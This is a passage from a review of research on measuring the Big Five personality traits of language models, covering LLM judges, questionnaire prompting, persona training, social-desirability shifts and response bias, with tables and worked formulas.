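Style affected conscientiousness scores far more than the prompt that asked the agent to be "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough". One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 already seems conscientious without instructions, so a prompt for high conscientiousness can't raise its scores much. Prompts for low conscientiousness would have tested this. A company that asks its sales agent to sound emotional or rational should still expect the agent's apparent personality to change.

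The correlations between judges show that these results do not depend heavily on the choice of Gemini. These correlations measure reliability, and high values are easier to obtain when the dialogues differ greatly. In casual chat, Gemini gave the maximum neuroticism score to every agent with the neurotic prompt, whatever its style. Much of the .90 correlation may therefore come from both judges separating these dialogues from the rest, which does not require fine distinctions. Too little variation between agents may explain the .50 for agreeableness. The judges' average scores for each combination differed by only about 0.3 points on this trait, but if nearly all the agents seem kind, even small disagreements lower the correlation.

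Nagao and colleagues state that agreement between judges does not show that the judges agree with people. Two judges can make the same mistake, and in the interview study, models agreed well with one another but poorly with the speakers. There is also reason to doubt the results for neuroticism in particular, because Yamamoto and Komatani's human readers hardly noticed it in GPT-4's text, although that study used another model and different dialogues.

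Studies that compare automatic personality scores with human ratings often use few examples. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an LLM judge's Big Five scores with a human's in 50 cases. The scores matched exactly in 62 per cent of cases and were within one point in 88 per cent. The human rater was one of the researchers and followed the same scoring instructions as the judge, so the result shows that the judge applied those instructions much as intended. Ordinary users without the instructions might rate personality differently.

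### When one model writes and another recognises

Using language models both to generate an agent's speech and to score its personality risks circularity. Suppose two models have learned from novels that anxious people apologise in every sentence. If a researcher prompts the first to sound anxious, it will apologise constantly, and the second will rate the text as high in neuroticism. The experiment will appear to succeed even if anxious people rarely talk this way and readers find the agent merely polite. A third model that learned from the same novels would give the same rating, so its agreement would not validate the result.

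Such scores can still be accurate. Models learn their associations from human writing, so readers may well share them. If they do, the judge's score correctly predicts perceived personality, even when the association is a false stereotype of anxious people. But the score would be poor evidence that the agent behaves like an anxious person in other respects. Contreras found that LLM judges' ratings follow models' self-reports more closely than human ratings do, which suggests that judges and readers can differ.

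Nagao and colleagues used a judge from a different company so that it would not favour its own style of writing, but this cannot remove associations that both models learned from similar text. Some evaluations make the problem worse by giving the judge the intended personality profile and asking whether a reply is consistent with it. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) reproduces a standard prompt of this kind. Inferring the profile from the reply alone is a harder and more informative test.

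Training a system on a language model's ratings can make automatic scoring more circular. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained models to express any chosen set of Big Five scores. About two thirds of their training examples came from dialogues in which speakers were told to show a high or low level of a trait. A Llama model then rated candidate replies for naturalness and match to the target personality, and the researchers trained the system to prefer the higher-rated ones. Three other language models judged the final results, but text tuned to score well with one model may also score well with others.

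Cho and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by also asking 59 people. The people and the judges read conversations between two agents and chose which agent showed more of a given trait, so guessing would be right half the time. The next table compares FATE-5 with two other methods on the same Llama model: prompting, which states the target scores in the instructions, and PsychAdapter, which adds trained adjustments inside the model.

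| Method | Correct choices, LLM judges | Correct choices, people | Naturalness (0–100), LLM judges | Naturalness (0–100), people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 64% | 73% | 39 | 74 |
| PsychAdapter | 77% | 71% | 15 | 54 |
| FATE-5 | 75% | 79% | 43 | 68 |

People could recognise the intended differences, so the traits were not detectable only by language models. But a developer who relied on the language-model judges would have made some different choices from one who relied on people. The judges recognised traits much better with PsychAdapter than with prompting, while people did about equally well with both. The judges also rated FATE-5 the most natural, whereas people preferred prompting. The human test covered only 50 dialogues, so chance may account for some of these differences. People also judged only which agent showed more of a trait, so it is unclear whether they would give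 either agent the score its designers intended.

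## Personality questionnaires answered by language models

Researchers can also give the questionnaire to the language model instead of using judges. People who fill in the BFI read 44 items in a fixed order and remember their earlier answers. With a model, the researcher decides what else it receives with each item and how to turn its output into an answer, and both choices can change the score.

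### How researchers administer an inventory

A typical prompt contains an instruction, one or more items and an answer scale. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) told six small open models to respond "as if you were a human taking a personality test" and to reply with only a number from 1 to 5. Without this wording, models may say that they have no personality or refuse to answer. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, which also told the model that it was human. But a model that follows this instruction describes a human character, which may differ from how it would describe itself as an AI assistant.

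Researchers also choose how much of the questionnaire to give the model at once. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately, so no answer could depend on another item. Fedorinina and colleagues put a whole questionnaire into one prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, mostly asked the items one by one in a continuing conversation, so the model received its earlier answers as input. A model that has just rated itself as outgoing may then rate itself as not shy because that answer is consistent with the earlier text.

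Finally, researchers need to extract an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each option on the scale. Researchers can take the most probable option or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The table shows an imaginary model that gives probabilities of .25, .45 and .30 to the answers 3, 4 and 5.

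| Temperature | Answers 3 | Answers 4 | Answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 57% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 39% | 32% |

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave their models the BFI-2 at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (r = −.59) and extraversion scores rose (r = .50), while the other three traits did not change significantly. They compare these results with research on human creativity. However, completely random answers average 3 on every BFI-2 trait, so added randomness can move a score without any change in disposition.

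Researchers then compute the profile as they do for people, but they usually repeat the questionnaire and average the runs.

### Reliable scores from simulated respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most thorough case that language models' personality scores can meet psychological standards. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model simulated 1,250 respondents, based on 50 short biographies. Each respondent answered 419 items: the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI and 75 items from 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity. This produced 523,750 answers per model.

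The researchers then checked whether the scores met three criteria. Answers to the items for each trait had to be consistent with one another. Scores for the same trait on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI had to correlate strongly, and these correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average. The IPIP-NEO scores also had to correlate with scores on the related tests as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness had to go with less reported aggression.

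Six of the models were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. All six failed, with average same-trait correlations between −.01 and .05. The table shows the twelve instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Same-trait correlation | Margin over different traits | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 | Poor to neutral |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 | Neutral to good |
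| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | Excellent |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .48 | Neutral to good |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 | Poor to neutral |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .29 | Neutral to good |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 | Neutral to good |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 | Unacceptable |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | Neutral to good |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | Poor to neutral |
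| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 | Neutral to good |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | Excellent |

Eight models received a favourable overall rating, but only five of them reached the .40 margin: the three larger Flan-PaLM models, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, claims validity only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

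The best same-trait correlations are higher than the .75 that John and colleagues found in students, but the models' scores on different traits were less distinct from one another. Subtracting the margin from the same-trait correlation gives an average correlation between different traits of about .39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and .42 for GPT-4o, compared with .19 in the students. A biography that made a simulated respondent more agreeable apparently tended to change its other traits too.

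All the variation in these data came from the prompts, so the results support using the inventories to check which character a model is playing. They don't show that GPT-4o and Llama have different personalities of their own.

### Graded adjectives and social-media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues next tried to set the traits deliberately. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and added words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to make nine levels. In the first experiment, each prompt set only one trait. For 11 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the prompted level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score rose by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's rose by only 0.78.

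Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. When the prompt set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt also set the other four traits, it rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o did best, with an average shift of at least 2.5 points.

To check the questionnaire scores against the models' writing, the researchers had the largest model in each family write social-media posts under the same single-trait prompts. Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, scored the posts. Its scores correlated .67 on average with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. They also correlated with the trait levels set in the prompts, from .47 for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B to .89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o.

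The comparison with people is uneven because the same prompt shapes both of a model's scores. If the prompted level correlates .90 with the questionnaire score and .75 with the personality in the posts, the questionnaire and the posts would correlate at .90 × .75 = .68 even if they had only the prompt in common. The observed .67 is therefore about what we would expect if the model were following the same instruction in two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that prompted traits carry over to free writing, but it provides little evidence about whether a model's unprompted scores predict its behaviour.

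### Assigning traits by prompt and by training

Persona prompts can use prose or numbers instead of graded adjectives. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a widely copied description of an open person, with "a vivid imagination and a passion for the arts". The description also mentions emotional expression, adventure, a sharp intellect and liberal views. These match the six facets of openness in the IPIP-NEO, so a model given this prompt before the test has practically been told how to answer the openness questions.

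Developers can also train a model to express a trait. In FATE-5, from October 2026, Cho and colleagues trained a small network that turns five target scores, each from 0 to 100, into a "soft prompt". This is a sequence of 64 vectors that the language model receives before the text and that works like an instruction, although it contains no words. The language model itself stays unchanged at this stage. The network learned from dialogue and from questionnaire answers that the researchers calculated from the target scores. On a five-point scale, the calculated answer for a target score t is

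forward-keyed item: 1 + 4 × t/100, rounded

reverse-keyed item: 5 − 4 × t/100, rounded.

For a target extraversion of 75, the network learned to make the language model answer 4 to "Is outgoing, sociable" and 2 to "Tends to be quiet". A second stage trained an add-on to the model to make the dialogue more natural.

Cho and colleagues trained on the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO and tested on the TIPI and the BFI-2. When they varied the target for one trait from 0 to 100, the questionnaire score correlated with the target at .97 to .99 across three language models. They also measured the root-mean-square error between the scores and random target profiles. Always answering in the middle would give an error of about 28.9 points. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B alongside how often LLM judges picked the right agent in the dialogue test.

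| Method | Correct choices in dialogue | Questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with target scores | 64% | 20.7 |
| Adding persona vectors to activations | 77% | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77% | 28.8 |
| FATE-5 | 75% | 10.5 |

Three of the methods made traits about equally recognisable in conversation, but only FATE-5, the one with questionnaire training, gave accurate questionnaire scores. The other two produced answers no closer to the target than guessing the same score every time. Some of that error may come from damage to the model's language, since judges rated the dialogues with persona vectors only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness. Still, a developer who looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that these two methods failed to change the model's personality.

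### Why the choice of test inventory matters

A model trained and tested on the same inventory can get a perfect score by learning which number goes with each item. Cho and colleagues partly avoided this by testing with other inventories, but "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be disorganized" appear in both the BFI and the BFI-2. Their dialogue test is better evidence. When they removed the questionnaire training, correct choices fell from 75 to 51 per cent, about the level of guessing. The training had therefore affected conversation as well as test answers, at least in the 100 dialogues they generated for each version.

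Even without special training, many models have learned how the inventories work. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the BFI. When asked to choose answers that would produce a given score, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points per item, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. GPT-5 also filled in the missing keyword in 79 per cent of items, compared with an average of 39 per cent for all models.

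Some of this knowledge may be ordinary language comprehension. The models were very good at matching items to traits, but anyone who knows what extraversion means can match "is talkative" to it without having seen the BFI. When asked to reproduce items given the questionnaire's name and the item number, the average model's answers were no closer to the original wording than a short definition of the trait is. GPT-5 did much better, which suggests memorisation. The source of the knowledge matters less than its effect when interpreting scores, because a model that can produce any requested score could also produce one that matches a persona prompt without following the persona elsewhere.

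### The default profile and social desirability

Most models give a flattering profile by default. In a typical example from *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026), Llama-3-8B scored 85 for agreeableness, 78 for conscientiousness and 31 for neuroticism on the 120-item IPIP-NEO, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models give more flattering profiles, some of them outside the usual human range.

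Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models give more socially desirable answers when the prompt makes it clearer that they are taking a personality test. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new conversation. The table compares GPT-4's scores with one item per conversation and with 20.

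| Trait | 1 item | 20 items | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models shifted in the desirable direction, and newer models generally shifted more. When the number of items increased from 1 to 10, the average shift was 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3. Paraphrasing the items and shuffling their order made little difference. Rewriting every item as reverse-keyed roughly halved GPT-4's shift, so a tendency to agree may explain some of the shift, but not all of it.

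Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models inferring that they are being evaluated. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality questionnaire more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one also changed its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items at once. But most of GPT-4's single-item scores were close to the midpoint of 3. In longer batches, it may therefore have stopped giving non-committal answers and begun answering as the helpful character it normally plays. The experiment cannot show which set of scores describes its behaviour better.

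Later models can still produce flattering profiles on request. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families to answer as 50 characters with known trait levels, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction made scores on all five traits significantly more favorable in all nine models.

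The researchers then paired the same statements so that each pair contained two about equally desirable statements from different traits, and the model had to choose which described it better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the characters' assigned traits somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment shows that this format makes faking harder, but it doesn't measure how much the models flatter themselves without being told to, because every comparison included an instruction to fake.

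The default profile is also not universal. In November 2026, Fedorinina and colleagues gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, including GPT-6-Luna. Most scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, although GPT-6-Luna scored low. Eighteen of the 22 also had raised scores on its lie scale, which is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Self-flattery alone would not explain both results, because it should lower neuroticism scores. The instruction to be human, the Russian wording or the different questionnaire could each have contributed, but the study did not vary them separately.

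### Item order, paraphrase, persona, reasoning and history

Tosato and colleagues built a set of tests called PERSIST to measure how much scores change when the questionnaire's content stays the same. They collected over two million responses from 25 open models, and added two Claude models for one comparison. The questionnaires were the BFI and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the basic experiment, each model answered the items in 250 random orders at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of its answers to each item.

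Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Other changes had mixed effects:

- **Paraphrase:** using 100 rewordings of each item made no significant difference to models below 50 billion parameters, but increased variation in the four larger ones.
- **Persona:** a Buddhist monk persona reduced variation and a schizophrenia persona increased it.
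- **Reasoning:** answers varied more when models reasoned before answering, although most also gave higher probabilities to the answers they chose.
- **History:** keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent.

Adapting the items to machines, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not help either. Answers varied about as much as before, so unsuitable items are unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. A possible explanation for the reasoning result is that those tests used a temperature of 0.6, so a model that wrote out its reasoning made many more random word choices before it reached an answer.

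A standard deviation of 0.3 is modest, although Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has that standard deviation. If the items vary independently, averaging nine of them reduces the standard deviation of the trait score to 0.1. A person's trait score would typically vary by 0.80 × √(1 − .85) = 0.31, given a standard deviation of 0.80 between people and a correlation of .85 between two administrations. But this variation builds up over months, while the models changed their answers because of item order alone. Small changes also matter more for models because their default profiles are so similar that a different item order could change which of two models appears more agreeable.

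Chatbots with memory may also answer questionnaires differently because of past conversations with their users. Fedorinina and colleagues had 15 volunteers fill in the inventories and then give them to the chatbot they used most. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated between .44 and .88 with their chatbot's. The researchers interpret this as partial alignment with users, but the correlations could arise without any adaptation, because some scales produce low scores for nearly everyone and others produce high scores. A chatbot's profile would have to match its own user's more closely than the other 14 users' to show that it had adapted.

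### Scores from a model's activations

In January 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed measuring a model's personality from its internal activations instead of its questionnaire answers. Their four-step method builds on persona vectors, which are the differences between a model's activations when it displays a trait and when it suppresses it.

1. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt that encourages a trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one.
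2. The researchers average the activations for each prompt and draw a line from the discouraging average to the encouraging one.
3. They calculate how far along this line the neutral average lies, from 0 at the discouraging end to 1 at the encouraging end.
4. An LLM judge rates the text from the two opposed prompts from 0 to 100, which turns the position on the line into a score:

score = discouraged rating + position × (encouraged rating − discouraged rating).

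If the judge rates the two sets of text 10 and 95, and the neutral average lies 0.6 of the way along the line, the score is 10 + 0.6 × 85 = 61.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with two questionnaires and with open questions scored by a judge, using ten versions of the prompts for each. Scores from their method varied least for every trait and model they tested. The table shows extraversion scores for two models, with standard deviations in brackets.

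| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| IPIP, 50 items | 47.5 (10.5) | 57.5 (9.8) |
| IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 66.7 (12.8) | 74.0 (7.1) |
| Open questions | 58.8 (15.3) | 39.3 (4.4) |
| Activations | 42.9 (2.5) | 51.0 (1.3) |

The lower variation shows that the activation scores depend less on wording, but not that they measure extraversion more accurately. The method assumes that a point halfway along the line means a medium level of the trait, and its scale depends on the judge's ratings. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both problems and claim only greater stability. Their method also needs access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for commercial models.

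The four methods give Llama-3-8B scores that differ by almost 35 points. Qwen scores as more extraverted than Llama on the open questions, but less extraverted on the other three methods. Stability cannot show which method is right, because a program that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable.

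## Response bias and the missing five-factor structure

Response bias alone can make scores stable, because a model that tends to choose high numbers may agree every time both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Researchers have looked for this bias in language models since 2023, and have also tested whether models' answers group into five factors as people's do.

### Agreement with opposite statements

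Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the models' answers with those of about a million people. They reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on the forward-keyed ones. The difference is near zero for a respondent who treats opposite statements as opposites, and 4 for one who answers 5 to everything.

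The difference averaged close to zero for people. It reached about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, significantly outside the usual human range. GPT-4's difference was 0.6, larger than 89 per cent of people's but not significantly outside that range.

In a second experiment, the models answered the BFI-2 as 100 characters with short descriptions such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." Without these descriptions, the GPT models gave almost the same answers every time, which left too little variation to analyse. In human responses, the 60 items form five groups of 12, with forward- and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. No model produced this pattern, though GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

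Sühr and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the correlations among items. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures this fit, and researchers usually want at least .95. The table shows averages over the five traits, with each item presented in a new conversation.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
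|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .85 | .47 | .46 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .39 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .50 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 |

GPT-4's answers have a higher alpha than people's, although the facet structure fits them much worse. Alpha rises whenever items share a common cause, whether or not that cause is the trait. The poor fit may partly reflect how the researchers specified or estimated the model. A model with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers almost as well as people's, and splitting that factor into three correlated facets should not make the fit appreciably worse, yet it dropped from .74 to .50.

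*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also reports mixed results for the BFI. When GPT-4 played characters with generic descriptions, most items loaded on their factors about as strongly as they do in people, but almost all the neuroticism items had loadings below .40. When it played another set of characters, the factor analysis failed. GPT-3.5's loadings were mostly low.

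A blurred factor structure may reflect response bias rather than an absence of the traits. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes the same problem in research on people aged 10 to 20. Some mostly chose 4 and 5 whatever the item said, while others mostly chose 1 and 2, and these differences obscured the usual personality structure. Researchers therefore need to separate the bias from the trait to interpret a failed factor analysis.

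### A model of trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with a simple equation:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise.

The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A positive bias means yea-saying and a negative bias means nay-saying. The noise differs from item to item and largely averages out over a long questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, a respondent's average answers before reverse-scoring are therefore

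forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 6 − trait + bias.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − 3.

The next table applies these formulas to the extraversion answers of two imaginary respondents.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer to forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4 |
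| Mean answer to reverse-keyed items | 1.8 | 4 |
| Estimated trait | 4.2 | 3 |
| Estimated bias | 0 | +1 |
| Score from forward-keyed items alone | 4.2 | 4 |
| Score from reverse-keyed items alone | 4.2 | 2 |

A describes the same outgoing character in both sets of items. B agrees equally with "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet", so B looks extraverted on forward-keyed items and introverted on reverse-keyed ones. A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would find A and B almost equally extraverted.

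The equation also shows how much a bias distorts an ordinary score. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the score after reverse-scoring is

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias.

Two of the BFI's ten openness items are reverse-keyed, so 60% of the bias remains in the score. Someone who answers 5 to every item has an estimated trait level of 3 and a bias of 2, so they score 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2. The difference that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice the bias, so GPT-3.5's bias is about 0.75. If GPT-3.5 had the same bias on the BFI, its openness score would be about 0.45 points too high. The bias would cancel on the BFI-2, which has equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items.

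These formulas assume that the bias is equally strong for both kinds of item and that the scale extends far enough to record it. A respondent with a trait of 5 and a bias of +1 cannot answer 6, so their means would be 5 and 2. The formulas would then give a trait of 4.5 and a bias of +0.5.

### What separates 56 models from one another

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Each model received each item in a separate conversation and answered as itself, without a persona. The researchers compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people.

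The main test was the correlation between respondents' mean ratings of forward and reverse items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those who agree more with "outgoing" items agree less with "quiet" ones. It is positive if they differ mostly in response bias, because those who agree more with one kind of item also agree more with the other.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
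|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number to every item, the most extreme form of response bias. Removing them weakens the correlations but does not change their direction.

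A correlation also gives the relative size of the two influences. Under the equation, the covariance of the forward and reverse means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, and each mean has a variance equal to their sum. If the correlation is r, it follows that

share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2.

For neuroticism, response bias accounted for (1 + .68) / 2 = 84 per cent of the differences between models and (1 − .82) / 2 = 9 per cent of the differences between people. Across the five traits, its share ranged from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people. Excluding the five models that gave constant responses would lower the range in models only slightly, to about 78 to 87 per cent.

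Bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models' answers, not 81 to 90 per cent of each answer. If every model were equally agreeable, even small differences in bias would account for all the differences between their answers. The shares are high partly because the models' estimated traits varied little. Most of the estimates were close to the midpoint, which fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 gave more neutral answers when it received one item per conversation.

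Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with an average human profile, and even the proprietary models were always more biased than that profile. This comparison is less fair because averaging people's answers cancels out yea-saying and nay-saying.

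Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. With 46 models, the study could easily have missed a modest decline in bias with size. The ten proprietary models date from spring 2026, so the results do not cover newer, more capable models.

### Yea-saying and nay-saying models

Sühr and colleagues suggested that models might agree too often because developers train them on human feedback, and people may prefer a model that agrees with them. But some of the 56 models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues argue that a general tendency to please would have biased them all towards agreement.

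Research on other kinds of question also finds biases in both directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts. When a neutral choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", became a yes/no question in English, answers equivalent to "no" increased by 31 to 203 per cent. Braun concludes that the models favoured the word "no" whatever it meant, but the published counts fit better with a tendency to reject statements. When asked whether they disagreed with a statement, all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied, so they seem to have leaned towards rejecting it. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

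The cause of the response bias remains unknown. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was similar in direction and size across the scales of one inventory, so random variation in the answers is not a good explanation. The bias therefore differs from the instability that Tosato and colleagues measured when they changed the order of the items. Misread negations do not explain it either, because removing reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations in the table by at most .08.

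### High consistency without a trait

A shared response bias can produce a high Cronbach's alpha. Suppose many models have the same level of extraversion and differ only in how strongly they tend to agree with items, and that their answers to any two items correlate .60. A scale of ten forward-keyed items would have an alpha of .94, which most researchers would accept as evidence of reliability. With five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, alpha would be −1.67. After reverse-scoring, a model that tends to agree scores high on the forward-keyed items and low on the reverse-keyed ones, so the two halves of the scale correlate negatively.

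Meyer and colleagues looked for this effect in 29 scales and tasks. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk with questionnaires or choice tasks such as lotteries. In a choice task, balanced keying means the risky option is sometimes labelled A and sometimes B, so that a preference for one label is not mistaken for a preference for risk.

Across scales, the proportion of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half and correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items in models' answers, compared with −.41 in people's. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, models answered more consistently than people, with alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced scales, models' consistency fell to about zero, with an alpha as low as −.52 on one task, while people remained clearly consistent.

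The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 when the researchers varied the procedure, and it was nearly the same for small and large models. They tried ten combinations of settings, such as keeping earlier items in the conversation, reading the answer from the model's probabilities or reversing the answer scale. They ran these tests only on the open models, so the results are weaker evidence about proprietary ones.

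Highly consistent scores on unbalanced scales are therefore not good evidence that a model has a trait. A researcher could even choose the result in advance by choosing the items. When Meyer and colleagues calculated each model's profile twice, once from each kind of item, the two profiles often differed considerably, including for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The differences were larger for risk than for personality.

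### Four traits that merge into one

In July 2026, Zierahn and colleagues published the largest test of the five-factor structure in language models. They first compared five Big Five inventories to see how well the items applied to these models. The original items lacked adequate content validity, but versions adapted to machines could reach it. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

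Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Meyer and colleagues' much larger percentages are compatible with this, because their study measured how much of the differences between models came from bias, and those differences can come mostly from bias even when they are very small.

The adapted items did not produce five factors. Four of the traits correlated with one another at .92 or more and effectively merged into one. A correlation of .92 means that two traits share about 85 per cent of their variance, so a model's score on one nearly determines its score on the other. In John and colleagues' student sample, the average correlation between traits was only .19.

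Alignment training may have contributed to the merger. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that training shifted scores in the socially desirable direction. If an analysis includes both kinds of model, such a shift can make unrelated traits look like one. For example, if half the models were instruction-tuned and scored 0.7 points higher on every trait, and the traits varied independently within each half with a standard deviation of 0.1, any two traits would correlate at about .92 over the whole group. Separate factor analyses of the two kinds of model would show whether this happened.

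Adapting human items may also be the wrong approach. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used items written about models' own habits, such as adding disclaimers, and about half of them were reverse-keyed. The five factors it found had alphas of at least .93. However, Contreras reverse-scored items according to the direction in which they loaded, so a high alpha alone cannot rule out response bias. If yea-saying made two opposite items load in the same direction, both would count towards the factor. The results also depended heavily on format. When the same topics appeared as short scenarios with four options, the models' order was unrelated to their order on the original items (r = −.07).

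### Evidence that models do differ

Critics of these negative results can cite *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which found reproducible profiles. The study gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the 50-item IPIP, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The prompt told each model to answer as an AI and to write "N/A" where an item had no stable AI equivalent.

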